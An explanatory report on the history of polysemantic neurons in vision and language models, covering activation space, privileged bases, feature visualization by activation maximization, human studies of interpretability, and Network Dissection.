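# From neurons to features: the history of polysemanticity in vision and language models

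## Neurons, activations and directions

A polysemantic neuron is a unit in an artificial neural network that responds to several unrelated things. The standard example comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Unit 55 in its mixed4e layer responds strongly to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images optimized to excite the unit contain eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. From these images, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Zoom In* that the unit was not detecting some subtle visual quality shared by cats and cars.

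This makes it hard to read a concept off a single neuron. If a unit stood for "cat", a high value would mean that the network had detected a cat, and a strong weight from that unit to a later one would show how the network uses that information. Neither inference works for unit 55. The meanings also multiply across connections. Olah and colleagues point out that a weight between two neurons with five meanings each is in effect 25 connections, which researchers can't consider individually.

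Partly for this reason, many researchers stopped treating the neuron as the unit of explanation and began looking for meaningful combinations of neurons, recently with a method called the sparse autoencoder. However, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, report that many of the units found by a related method closely match single neurons in the original model.

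### From an input to a vector

A typical layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers $x$, multiplies it by a matrix of learned weights $W$, adds a learned offset $b$, and passes each of the resulting numbers through a fixed nonlinear function $\sigma$:

$$h = \sigma(Wx + b)$$

A common choice of $\sigma$ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Each coordinate of $h$ corresponds to one neuron, and its value on a given input is that neuron's activation. A layer with 500 neurons therefore turns any input into 500 numbers, or equivalently into a point in a 500-dimensional space with one axis per neuron. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, calls this space activation space.

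A convolutional layer in an image network applies the same small set of weights at every position of the image, so its output is a block of numbers with a height, a width and a depth. Each slice along the depth is called a channel. *Feature Visualization* uses "neuron" for one channel at one position and "channel" for the whole slice. But most writers call the whole channel a neuron, because it uses the same weights at every position and so amounts to one detector applied across the image. Unit 55 is one such channel.

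In a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, the neurons are harder to locate. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector for each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named this vector the residual stream. It starts as the embedding, a learned vector for the token, and every later component adds its output to it, so that at any depth the stream is simply the sum of the embedding and everything added since. Those components come in two kinds. Attention heads move information from one token position to another. A multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately, in two steps:

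$$h = \sigma(W_1 x + b_1), \qquad \Delta x = W_2 h + b_2$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream at one position, $h$ is the MLP's hidden layer, and $\Delta x$ is what the MLP adds back to the stream. The neurons of a transformer are the coordinates of $h$. There are typically four times as many of them as the residual stream has dimensions. Each one has a row of $W_1$, which determines what excites it, and a column of $W_2$, which determines what it contributes to the stream when it is active. (Many recent models, Llama 3 among them, use a gated variant in which $h$ is the product of two such projections, coordinate by coordinate. The coordinates of $h$ still count as the neurons.)

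The coordinates of the residual stream and of the MLP's output $\Delta x$ are not neurons in this sense, although they too are numbers in a list.

### Directions and readouts

A direction is a vector $v$ in activation space, which is to say a weighted combination of neurons. To find out how far an activation vector $h$ points along $v$, one takes the dot product:

$$v \cdot h = v_1 h_1 + v_2 h_2 + \dots + v_n h_n$$

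This number is the readout of $h$ along $v$. If $v$ has a one in the $i$-th place and zeros elsewhere, the readout is the activation of neuron $i$, so reading a single neuron is a special case of reading along a direction.

Suppose a layer has only two neurons. A cat in the picture adds (2, 1) to the layer's activation vector and a car adds (1, 2), with a larger car adding proportionally more.

| Picture | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Readout along (2/3, −1/3) |
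|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Car | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Large car | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Cat and car | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Both neurons respond to both animals and vehicles. Neuron 1 gives the same value for a cat as for a large car, so no threshold on it will separate the two. But two thirds of neuron 1 minus one third of neuron 2 is 1 when there is a cat and 0 when there isn't, regardless of any cars. The direction (−1/3, 2/3) does the same for cars. The layer therefore represents both concepts, even though neither neuron matches one. The next layer can use these directions because each of its neurons first takes a dot product of the activations with its own weights.

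The cat adds to the vector along (2, 1), but reading along (2, 1) works poorly because it gives 5 for a cat and 4 for a car. The best direction for reading a property matches the direction the network writes it along only if the other properties lie at right angles to it. With two properties and two neurons, linear readouts can always correct for the overlap as long as the properties are written along different lines, but with three properties and two neurons, no set of linear readouts can remove all the false signals. Researchers later called this situation superposition.

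Real networks also contain useful combinations of neurons. *Feature Visualization* describes one neuron for black-and-white images and another for mosaics. An image optimized to excite the sum of the two comes out as a black-and-white mosaic. How widely this holds is an empirical question. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that concepts in general correspond to directions, so that a dot product measures how strongly a concept is present. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat it as a useful approximation in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They cite as support the success of simple linear classifiers trained on activations, and of attempts to change a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. They also list evidence against it, namely representations that spread over several interacting dimensions or need a nonlinear step to decode.

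### Privileged bases

The axes of activation space, which correspond to individual neurons, are only a few of the infinitely many directions that could carry a concept. The usual reason for looking at neurons first is that in some spaces the architecture makes the axes special. Such a space is said to have a privileged basis.

It is easiest to start with a space that has none. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, use word embeddings. Multiply every embedding $x$ by some invertible matrix $M$, and multiply the weights $W$ that come next by its inverse. Then

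$$(W M^{-1})(M x) = W x$$

and the model's outputs are exactly what they were before, although every coordinate of every embedding has changed. There can't be anything special about coordinate 7 if one can scramble it without any effect. The same argument applies to the residual stream, since the rest of the transformer reads from it and writes to it through matrices that could absorb the change (the normalization step that precedes each reading complicates this a little).

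A nonlinearity that acts on each coordinate separately makes the choice of axes part of what the network computes. For example, ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the space is first rotated by 45 degrees, the same vector becomes (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). Because the two results differ, a rotation of the layer can no longer be undone by adjusting the next set of weights. The nonlinearity also favors aligning properties with neurons during training, since a property that lies along one axis gets its own threshold, whereas a property spread over ten neurons has to pass through ten thresholds together with whatever else those neurons carry.

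Elhage and colleagues use the word "neuron" only for the axes of a privileged basis, which in a transformer are the units in the MLP's hidden layer. They note that a privileged basis makes it sensible to ask whether a neuron is interpretable, but doesn't guarantee that it is.

Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, tested whether the nonlinearity has this effect. Bird trained small autoencoders (networks that learn to reproduce their input) on two standard sets of small images, using activation functions that acted along chosen directions other than the neuron axes. One network had 24 neurons and 48 chosen directions. Bird then swept a narrow cone through the activation space and counted the activation vectors inside it at each angle. The vectors showed no clustering before training, but afterward they clustered around the chosen directions or their opposites, and not around the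 neuron axes. The layer that Bird measured had no activation function directly before it, so the clustering must have come from the learned weights rather than from the function squashing the vectors directly. The networks were tiny and had one kind of task, and clustering around an axis doesn't show that the axis means anything to a person. Still, the result is good evidence that the nonlinearity gives the axes their special status.

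In large transformers, a few coordinates of the residual stream take values up to 20 times larger than any other, which should not happen if the coordinates are arbitrary, as the matrix argument suggests. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, reproduced the effect in a model with 200 million parameters, where a typical layer had between 20 and 60 such coordinates out of 1,280. They ruled out the normalization step as the cause and found strong evidence against rounding error. Models forced to use randomly rotated coordinates trained just as well, so transformers don't need the special axes. They tentatively attribute the effect to Adam, the standard training algorithm. Adam rescales the update to each weight separately, so it depends on the coordinates in which the weights are stored and can favour some axes even where the architecture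 does not.

Researchers comparing neurons with learned alternatives have to decide which numbers to call neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe that earlier comparisons used the coordinates of the MLP's output, which has no privileged basis. They searched Llama 3.1 8B for small sets of coordinates that preserve its choice between singular and plural verbs when all other coordinates are fixed at their average values. Sets drawn from the MLP's hidden layer were about 100 times smaller than sets drawn from its output. They hypothesize that the hidden layer's privileged basis explains the difference. The main test covers only four sentence patterns, but the difference is large enough to be wary of any conclusion about "neurons" that doesn't specify which vector it concerns.

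### Local and distributed codes

Researchers were asking whether one unit should stand for one concept long before deep learning. Feldman (1986), in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*, described two traditional extremes in theories of memory, a "one-concept, one-neuron" view and a view in which each concept is spread across all the neurons, as in a hologram. Neuroscientists call the unit that the first view requires a grandmother cell, after an imagined brain cell that fires only for one's grandmother.

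*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) gave the definitions of local and distributed representation that people still use. In a local representation, each entity has one unit. In a distributed representation, each entity is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in representing many entities. This is close to a description of a polysemantic neuron, three decades before unit 55, and Hinton and colleagues considered the sharing of units an advantage. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. With a local code, this changes the connections of the chimpanzee unit but not those of the gorilla unit. With a distributed code, the patterns for chimpanzees and gorillas share units, so the network's estimate that gorillas like onions automatically rises too. If the entities that share units are unrelated, the same effect is harmful,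 and Hinton and colleagues call it interference.

Neuroscientists have found something similar in brains. Many cells show mixed selectivity, which means they respond to combinations of task variables rather than to any single one.

"Distributed" can describe several kinds of code. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, borrows examples from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe in which a handful of on-off neurons must represent coloured shapes. A purely local code has a neuron for every pair, such as "green square". Another code uses fewer neurons, with one for each colour and one for each shape, so that a green square switches on two. This could be called distributed, though every neuron still has a clear meaning. A third code gives each coloured shape an arbitrary pattern over just four neurons, which allows 16 patterns. It uses the fewest neurons, but no linear readout can pick out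 most of the colours. In Thorpe's remaining code, neurons A and B together represent green, and D and E together represent square. The sums A + B and D + E have clear meanings, although none of these neurons does alone. If networks use this last kind of code, polysemantic neurons are much less of an obstacle, because there are meaningful directions to find.

In the class notes *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, Bau (2024) calls the one-unit view the local representation hypothesis and concludes that some neurons in trained networks seem to fit it but many don't.

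### What "feature" means

The word "feature" is a major source of confusion in this literature because its meaning changed as the theory developed. The 2020 glossary by Olah and colleagues defines a feature as any scalar function of the input, which in practice is a direction and often just a neuron. Under this definition a feature can itself be polysemantic, and the glossary has an entry for polysemantic features, with "pure" as the opposite. Two years later, Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and used the one in which a feature is a property of the input that a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron to. They admitted that this is slightly circular, but it locates features in the input rather than in the network being studied, so a polysemantic neuron is one neuron that responds to several features. Barez and colleagues instead define a feature as a geometric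 structure in the model's activation space that both predicts a concept and has a causal effect on behaviour related to it. People who train sparse autoencoders routinely call each learned unit a "feature", whether or not anyone has shown that it corresponds to something.

In this report, a feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "curve here" or "Arabic script". A claim that a model has a certain feature is a hypothesis about the model. A dictionary feature is a unit learned by a sparse autoencoder or a similar method, and is only a candidate for a feature as defined above. A neuron that responds to only one feature is now called monosemantic; the 2020 glossary used the word "pure".

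## How feature visualization finds what excites a neuron

Researchers usually learn what a neuron detects by finding the inputs that activate it most, called its preferred stimuli. The approach comes from neuroscience. In the 1950s, Hubel and Wiesel showed pictures to a cat while recording from cells in its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for a bar of light in certain positions and orientations. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) describes the search for preferred stimuli in artificial networks as a continuation of that work.

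The simplest way to find what excites an artificial neuron is to run a large dataset through the network and keep the images that activate the neuron most, called dataset examples. But it is often unclear how many to keep, what they have in common, and which part of each image excites the neuron. So Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, directly computed the input that most excites the neuron, which they called activation maximization. They reasoned that this input could be "a good first-order representation of what a unit is doing", and much of the later work on single neurons rests on that assumption.

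### Following the gradient

Let $a(x)$ be a neuron's activation on input $x$. Erhan and colleagues looked for

$$x^* = \arg\max_{\|x\| = \rho} a(x)$$

which is the input with the highest activation among all inputs of a fixed size $\rho$. Later methods mostly replace the constraint with a penalty $R(x)$, called a regularizer, which is large for images that look unnatural:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \, \big(a(x) - R(x)\big)$$

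Even the simplest neuron needs some limit of this kind. Before its nonlinearity, a neuron in the first layer computes $w \cdot x$ plus a constant, which one can increase forever by scaling up $x$. With the penalty $R(x) = \lambda \|x\|^2 / 2$, the maximum lies at $x = w/\lambda$, so the optimized image is just a picture of the neuron's own weights. Deeper neurons have no such formula, and the search has to go in small steps:

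1. Start from an image of random noise.
2. Run it through the network and record the neuron's activation.
3. Work backward through the network to get the derivative of the activation with respect to every pixel. Training uses the same calculation, but here the weights stay fixed and the image changes.
4. Change every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation and lowers the penalty, then return to step 2.

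In symbols, with step sizes $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon_1 \frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t} - \epsilon_2 \frac{\partial R(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

For an image network, $a(x)$ is usually the activation of a channel, averaged over all positions. It can also be the readout along any direction in activation space.

Erhan and colleagues tried this on small networks trained on handwritten digits and on 12 × 12 pixel patches of photographs. They ran the search from nine random starting images for each unit, and most of the runs ended at roughly the same pattern. This surprised them, because a unit in the third layer is a complicated function of its input and could have had many separate peaks. If neurons in general had only one peak, a single picture would largely describe each of them. But with patches of 20 × 20 pixels, the search no longer settled on one pattern.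 They suspected that the earlier runs had agreed only because the smaller images were so simple.

### Keeping out the noise

Without a regularizer, the procedure produces high-frequency noise on a large image classifier, with fine patterns that change from one pixel to the next. Nguyen and colleagues show an image optimized for a classifier's "bell pepper" output. The network classifies it as a bell pepper, but a person can't recognize anything in it. The noise seems closely related to adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them. *Feature Visualization*, by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, traces part of the noise to layers that skip positions or pool neighbouring ones, since these leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient. The article sorts the remedies into three families.

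Frequency penalties act on the noise directly. A common choice is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$R(x) = \lambda \sum_{i,j} \big( |x_{i+1,j} - x_{i,j}| + |x_{i,j+1} - x_{i,j}| \big)$$

Blurring the image a little at every step has a similar effect. Unfortunately, both also suppress real edges, which are high-frequency patterns too.

Transformation robustness means randomly shifting, rotating or rescaling the image before each optimization step. Noise that depends on exact alignment with the pixel grid no longer excites the neuron when the image moves by a few pixels, but an eye still excites an eye detector. Small changes are enough. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert shifted their images by up to 16 pixels, rescaled them by up to 5% and rotated them by up to 5 degrees.

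Learned priors restrict the search to images that a second model considers realistic. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016), this second model is a generator $G$ that turns a list of 4,096 numbers into a picture, and the search runs over the list $z$ instead of the pixels:

$$z^* = \arg\max_z \, \big(a(G(z)) - R(z)\big)$$

The results look almost like photographs, but it is hard to tell which parts come from the neuron and which from the generator. If the generator can only produce whole dogs, a neuron that responds to dog ears may look like one that responds to whole dogs.

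Weak regularization lets the image show exactly what the neuron responds to, but much of that may never occur in a real picture. Strong regularization makes the image realistic, but it may then contain things that merely tend to accompany what the neuron responds to. Dataset examples are at the realistic end of this spectrum.

*Feature Visualization* also changes the coordinates of the search. Any image is a sum of waves of different frequencies, and the Fourier transform gives the strength of each wave. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert optimized these strengths instead of the pixels, after rescaling them so that every frequency carries the same energy in typical images. In photographs, the strength of a wave falls roughly in inverse proportion to its frequency, so under plain gradient ascent the rescaling slows a wave by a factor of about 100 relative to one with a tenth of its frequency.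 They also removed the correlations between colours. The set of local maxima stays the same, but the search tends to reach a different one. The images came out much better and took fewer steps, although it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from faster progress toward the same image and how much from a hidden bias toward smooth ones.

Researchers still use much of this toolkit, often on targets other than neurons. *Probing the Probes* (2025) applies the random transformations to directions that represent human-chosen concepts, and reports that optimization without the transformations still often produces high-frequency artifacts. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) uses the Fourier method on the units of a sparse autoencoder.

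### Optimized images and dataset examples

The main argument for optimizing an image is that it separates the causes of a neuron's activation from things that merely occur with them. If a neuron's top dataset examples all show birds on branches, the neuron may respond to the bird, the branch or both. An optimized image contains only what raises the activation, so a branch should not appear if the neuron ignores branches.

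Dataset examples can show many kinds of input that activate a neuron, at any chosen strength, whereas a single run of the optimizer gives one image at the extreme. Changing the random starting point doesn't help much. Erhan and colleagues had seen the search fail to settle when patches were larger, but Nguyen and colleagues report that different starts often converge to similar results in later networks as well. This is a problem because many neurons have several facets, or distinct kinds of input that activate them. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) addresses it by starting the optimizer from the average image of each of several clusters of training images.

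Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert instead optimize several images at once and reward them for being different. For each image they compute a Gram matrix $G$, whose entry for channels $i$ and $j$ is the product of the two channels' activations, summed over all positions:

$$G_{ij} = \sum_{x,y} h_i(x,y)\, h_j(x,y)$$

The matrix records which channels are active together but not where in the image, so moving the same object to another corner doesn't count as a difference. The diversity term is the negative of the cosine similarity between the matrices, summed over all pairs of images $a$ and $b$:

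$$C = -\sum_{a} \sum_{b \neq a} \frac{\mathrm{vec}(G_a) \cdot \mathrm{vec}(G_b)}{\|\mathrm{vec}(G_a)\| \, \|\mathrm{vec}(G_b)\|}$$

Here vec writes out a matrix as one long list of numbers. The optimizer maximizes $C$ together with the activations.

The ordinary optimized image for unit 143 in layer mixed4a of InceptionV1 contains eyes and downward curves, which suggests that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. But when a diversity term is added to the optimization, some of the images have no eyes and one has upward curves, so the unit seems to respond mainly to fur. The dataset examples are broadly consistent with this, and they include a spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur. For unit 55 in layer mixed4e, the diversity term produced images of cats, foxes and cars.

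The diversity term, which pushes the images to differ from one another, can introduce unrelated things, such as stray eyes. It can also make the images differ in unnatural ways, for example by blending soccer balls with golf balls instead of showing each separately. Nobody knows how different two images should be, or which measure of difference to use.

### Whether the images help people predict activations

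For about a decade, researchers judged feature visualizations mostly by looking at them. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether people can use them to predict what a neuron will do. Participants saw nine images that strongly activate a channel of InceptionV1 and nine that activate it least. They then had to say which of two new photographs, one from each end of the channel's range, activates it strongly. With optimized reference images, the ten participants in the first experiment were right 82% of the time. With photographs as reference images, which the researchers had included only as a baseline, they were right 92% of the time and answered almost four seconds faster. Without any reference images, they were close to the 50% expected by chance.

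A second experiment, with 23 participants, gave the same ranking. People who knew convolutional networks did no better than laypeople, and channels that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had picked out as especially interpretable were not significantly easier than random ones.

One objection is that photographs had an unfair advantage, because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that the point of explaining a network is usually to understand how it handles natural images. This seems right for most purposes, but the experiment then measures how well people can match one set of pictures to another, and doesn't directly test the claim that optimized images separate causes from correlates.

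Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested that claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activates a channel and made two copies, each with a square patch in a different place, filled with the average colour of the area it covered. One patch reduced the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Someone who knows which part of the picture causes the activation should be able to tell which copy still excites the channel. Participants were right about 68% of the time with optimized images for reference, 66% to 67% with photographs or a mixture of both, and 60% with no reference images. The optimized images helped a little, but there was no sign that they gave people the special causal insight that is supposed to justify using them. The images may well contain information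 about what causes the activation, but if so, people can't make much use of it.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) found that larger and better networks were no easier to understand, although they have more neurons to spread their features over. The study repeated the prediction task on 767 units from nine models, with more than 1,900 participants. The models ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters, to one with 89 million, and the training sets from one million to 400 million images. With photographs for reference, participants scored about 80% on every model, and no higher on any of the newer models than on InceptionV1. Optimized images were less helpful than photographs wherever the experiment included them, even for a network trained to resist adversarial examples, whose visualizations should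 be cleaner.

Both prediction experiments used a flawed task. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the strongly activating reference images with images from the middle of each unit's range, which give very little information about what the unit detects. Participants should have dropped to 50%, the level expected from guessing, but they scored 60.0% on the network ResNet-50 and 53.6% on ViT-B/32, apparently by ruling out the photograph that resembled the least activating images. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel had reported a higher score for ResNet-50 than for ViT-B/32, 83% to 80%, but ViT-B/32 scores higher when these baselines are subtracted.

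This makes small differences between models unreliable, but it casts less doubt on the finding that photographs are more helpful than optimized images. Borowski and colleagues also ran a version with a single strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, which leaves little room for elimination, and photographs still did better, at 73% to about 65%.

Colin and colleagues later used a task without this shortcut. They asked people to click on the part of a new image where a unit would be active, and scored the clicks on a scale where 50 is chance. The units came from sparse autoencoders, so the test avoided the polysemanticity of individual neurons. A vision transformer trained on labelled images scored 86, while four more recent general-purpose models of the same size class scored between 71 and 80. Interpretability did not correlate with performance on any of three vision benchmarks,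 though with only six models a moderate correlation would be easy to miss. Together with the 2023 results, this is decent evidence that vision models don't become more interpretable merely by becoming more capable.

### Networks whose visualizations mislead

An optimized image could be easy to understand and still wrong about the neuron. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks in which this happens. They started from two units in the last layer of InceptionV1, one for feathers with activation $F$ and one for donuts with activation $D$. They then trained a small classifier whose output $E$ is 1 for natural images and 0 for the images that occur during optimization. This is easy, because optimization starts from noise and never gets close to a photograph. With a large constant $k$, one can write the new unit $A$ as

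$$A = \mathrm{ReLU}(D - kE) + \mathrm{ReLU}\big(F - k(1 - E)\big)$$

On a photograph, $E = 1$ removes the first term, and $A$ detects feathers. During optimization, $E = 0$ removes the second term, and the resulting image shows a donut. Geirhos and colleagues did this for the whole last layer, so that each unit's visualization was the image of some other unit. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

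A second method of manipulating visualizations needs no classifier. Optimized images usually activate units far more strongly than any photograph does, so one can add a component to the network that stays inactive until the activation exceeds its natural range. This made all 512 units in one layer of ResNet-50 produce nearly the same visualization without changing the network's accuracy.

These networks show that a model's builder can deceive an inspector who relies on feature visualization, but not that the method is misleading on ordinary networks. To test that, Geirhos and colleagues compared how an unaltered InceptionV1 processes photographs of a class and images optimized for the same class. They measured how similar the activations were in each layer, on a scale where 1 is the similarity of two photographs of the same class and 0 is that of two photographs of different classes. The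 similarity stayed near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. An optimized image of a cat therefore excites the "cat" output largely without exciting the earlier neurons that photographs of cats excite.

Some of this gap is harmless, because a picture without a natural background will have different colours and textures from a photograph. But the gap extends to layers that supposedly detect parts of objects, where the network should respond to a good picture of a cat as it does to photographs of cats. The comparison covers only output units, whose correct meaning is known, so it is uncertain how far it applies to neurons in the middle layers.

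Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what any such method can guarantee. Suppose someone knows a neuron's highest and lowest activations and the two images that produce them. Guessing the midpoint for every other image gives an error of at most half the range. For neural networks in general, no way of using the two images can guarantee a smaller error, because there is always another function with the same two extremes and very different values elsewhere. The same limit applies even to well-behaved functions such as convex ones.

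The theorem concerns the worst case, and trained neurons presumably don't behave that badly, since participants in the prediction experiments did learn something from the images. Top dataset examples have the same limitation as feature visualizations, because they don't show how a neuron responds across the rest of its range. Geirhos and colleagues still consider feature visualization useful for generating hypotheses rather than confirming them. They recommend always using it alongside dataset examples, although other researchers have shown that a network's builder can manipulate those as well.

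### Attempts to repair the method

One response is to stop maximizing activation. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) do this in *VITAL*, after showing that the standard method works badly on newer networks. When they used the Fourier method to optimize images for ImageNet classes in ResNet-50, the network assigned only 21% of the images to the intended class. This can happen because an image that raises the output for one class may raise the output for a similar class even more. CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, recognized the intended class in 7% of the images, compared with 69% of real photographs.

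One method collects real images that activate the target and records the distributions of earlier layers' activations on them. It then optimizes an image until its activations have the same distributions. This discourages patterns that repeat all over the image, because they produce too many high values. ResNet-50 correctly classified 99.9% of the resulting images, and CLIP recognized 67%. In a study with 58 people, participants also found the images easier to interpret than those from earlier methods.

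This makes the images much more legible but loses some of the benefit of optimization, because the images can only be as varied as the real ones used as the reference. For a neuron in the middle of the network, the reference is the set of real image patches that activate it most. Görgün and colleagues weight each earlier activation by its estimated relevance to the target, which should remove some of the misleading background.

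*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) adds newer evidence that higher activation doesn't mean a clearer picture. It applies the technique to a model that predicts human brain activity. Repeated runs for a brain area known to respond to faces all produced something like a face, but the clearest face was not the image with the highest predicted response. The paper recommends choosing among several runs by eye, which gives a more legible image but also makes it easier to find what one expects.

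### What the maximum leaves out

Optimized images and top dataset examples both show only what activates a neuron most strongly, which makes neurons look more monosemantic than they are.

Suppose a neuron's activations are spread evenly between 0 and 10 for cat faces and between 0 and 8 for car fronts, and a dataset contains 1,000 pictures of each.

| Activation | Cats | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | 200 | 0 |
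| 4 to 8 | 400 | 500 |
| 0 to 4 | 400 | 500 |

The nine top images are all cats, and an optimizer that finds the highest peak in activation will also draw a cat. A researcher would reasonably call this a cat neuron, even though most of the images that moderately activate it show cars. The diversity term may not reveal the cars either, because drawing a car would lower the activation, possibly by more than drawing a different kind of cat would.

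Zimmermann and colleagues' 2023 experiments suggest that real neurons have a problem of this kind. For two of their models, they made the task harder by taking the test photographs from around the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of the very top. People's performance fell sharply when the reference images were photographs, and nearly to chance when they were optimized images. The units people had understood best at the very top of the activation range were not reliably the ones they understood best at this lower level.

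Zimmermann and colleagues checked whether the units' activations fall into separate clusters, which might have meant that the harder photographs came from a different mode of behaviour. They found a single smooth distribution, but this doesn't rule out a change in content, because the cats and cars in the example also overlap smoothly. The drop doesn't prove polysemanticity either, because a weaker instance of the same feature is also harder to spot.

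Strong activations are worth focusing on because they affect the next layer more than weak ones do, and a neuron's weakest activations may be little more than noise. But moderate activations are far more common, and later layers receive them too. The bias from looking only at top examples also occurs in language models. In BERT, a neuron's top examples can suggest one simple concept in one collection of text and a different concept in another.

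*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) criticizes earlier methods of describing neurons in words for relying on the samples that activate a neuron most, which will suggest a meaning even for a neuron with no well-defined function. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reduces the cost of checking a description against a wider range of inputs. It chooses images for human raters by importance sampling, which favors the most informative images and then corrects for the uneven selection. This and a better way of combining the ratings cut the estimated cost of a large study from $108,000 to $720.

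## Whether single neurons are special directions

A researcher who calls a neuron a cat detector because the images that activate it most all show cats is assuming that an arbitrary direction in activation space would not have given such a coherent set, and that the network uses this neuron to recognize cats. Between 2013 and 2018, researchers disputed both assumptions.

### Random directions look meaningful too

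Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, compared neurons with random directions. For each neuron in a layer, they found the images from outside the training set that activated it most. They then drew a random vector $v$ and found the images with the highest $v \cdot h$, where $h$ is the layer's activation vector. They did this for a small network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and for AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier.

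The top images for random directions looked as coherent as those for single neurons. One MNIST neuron responded most to 0s, 5s and 6s, which share a round stroke at the bottom, while the top images for one random direction were all 2s with a loop at the lower left. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the neurons are no better than a random set of axes for inspecting a layer, and that the meaning lies in the space as a whole.

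If infinitely many other directions in a layer can be labelled as well as its neurons, we could label a neuron accurately and still learn little about how the network works. We would have no reason to think that the network divides its work neuron by neuron, and a complete list of neuron labels would be one arbitrary description of the layer among many.

The main weakness of the experiment is that the researchers judged the images by eye. They showed a few rows of pictures and didn't count how many directions of each kind were coherent. It is easy to find something in common among a handful of images, especially if the description can join two features with "or". Two of the eight MNIST captions do this, including one for a neuron sensitive to an "upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke".

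Almost any direction could also have coherent top images simply because similar pictures tend to have similar activation vectors. The pictures furthest out in any direction are therefore probably close to one another and look alike. Szegedy and colleagues themselves note that inspecting top images does not explain the network's behaviour on any other inputs.

### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced visual judgement with a score. They merged several labelled image collections into one dataset, called Broden, with 1,197 concepts that range from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. For most concepts, the labels mark exactly which pixels show it. The method tests how well each neuron's activations pick out the same pixels:

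1. Run every image through the network and record the neuron's activation at each position.
2. Find the threshold that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the image and mark the pixels above the threshold. Call the marked pixels $M$.
4. For each concept, let $L$ be the pixels that carry its label, and compute the intersection over union (IoU) across the dataset:

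$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap L|}{|M \cup L|}$$

5. Label the neuron with its highest-scoring concept, and count it as a detector if the score is above 0.04.

A layer's overall score is its number of unique detectors, which means the number of different concepts that at least one neuron detects.

Suppose a neuron marks 100 pixels in a tiny dataset, lamps cover 150, and 30 pixels are in both sets. The union has 100 + 150 − 30 = 220 pixels, so the IoU is 30/220, or about 0.14. The neuron easily counts as a lamp detector, although 70% of the pixels it marks don't show a lamp. Suppose another 25 of its pixels show bells, which cover 120 pixels in total. The IoU for bells is 25/195, or about 0.13, so the neuron also passes the test for bells. But Network Dissection keeps only the top label, so it reports the neuron as a lamp detector and leaves out the bells.

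This makes the method a poor tool for finding polysemantic neurons. Unit 55 could appear in the results only as a cat detector or a car detector. Bau and colleagues knew that one neuron could detect several concepts, but they wanted to know how many concepts a layer separates, and one label per neuron was enough for that. An extended version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), mentions a neuron that responds to both horses and dogs, and another that responds to white ellipsoids and jets. These neurons may not be truly polysemantic, since the two things in each pair look somewhat alike, but a single label would hide a clearer case in the same way.

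The list of concepts also limits what the method can find, because a neuron that detects something outside Broden gets a low score even if its meaning is clear. Zhou, Bau and colleagues tested the labels with human raters, using AlexNet neurons that people had been able to describe. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the descriptions written by people. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels but 82% of the human descriptions. Bau and colleagues attribute the poor first-layer result to Broden having few colours and textures.

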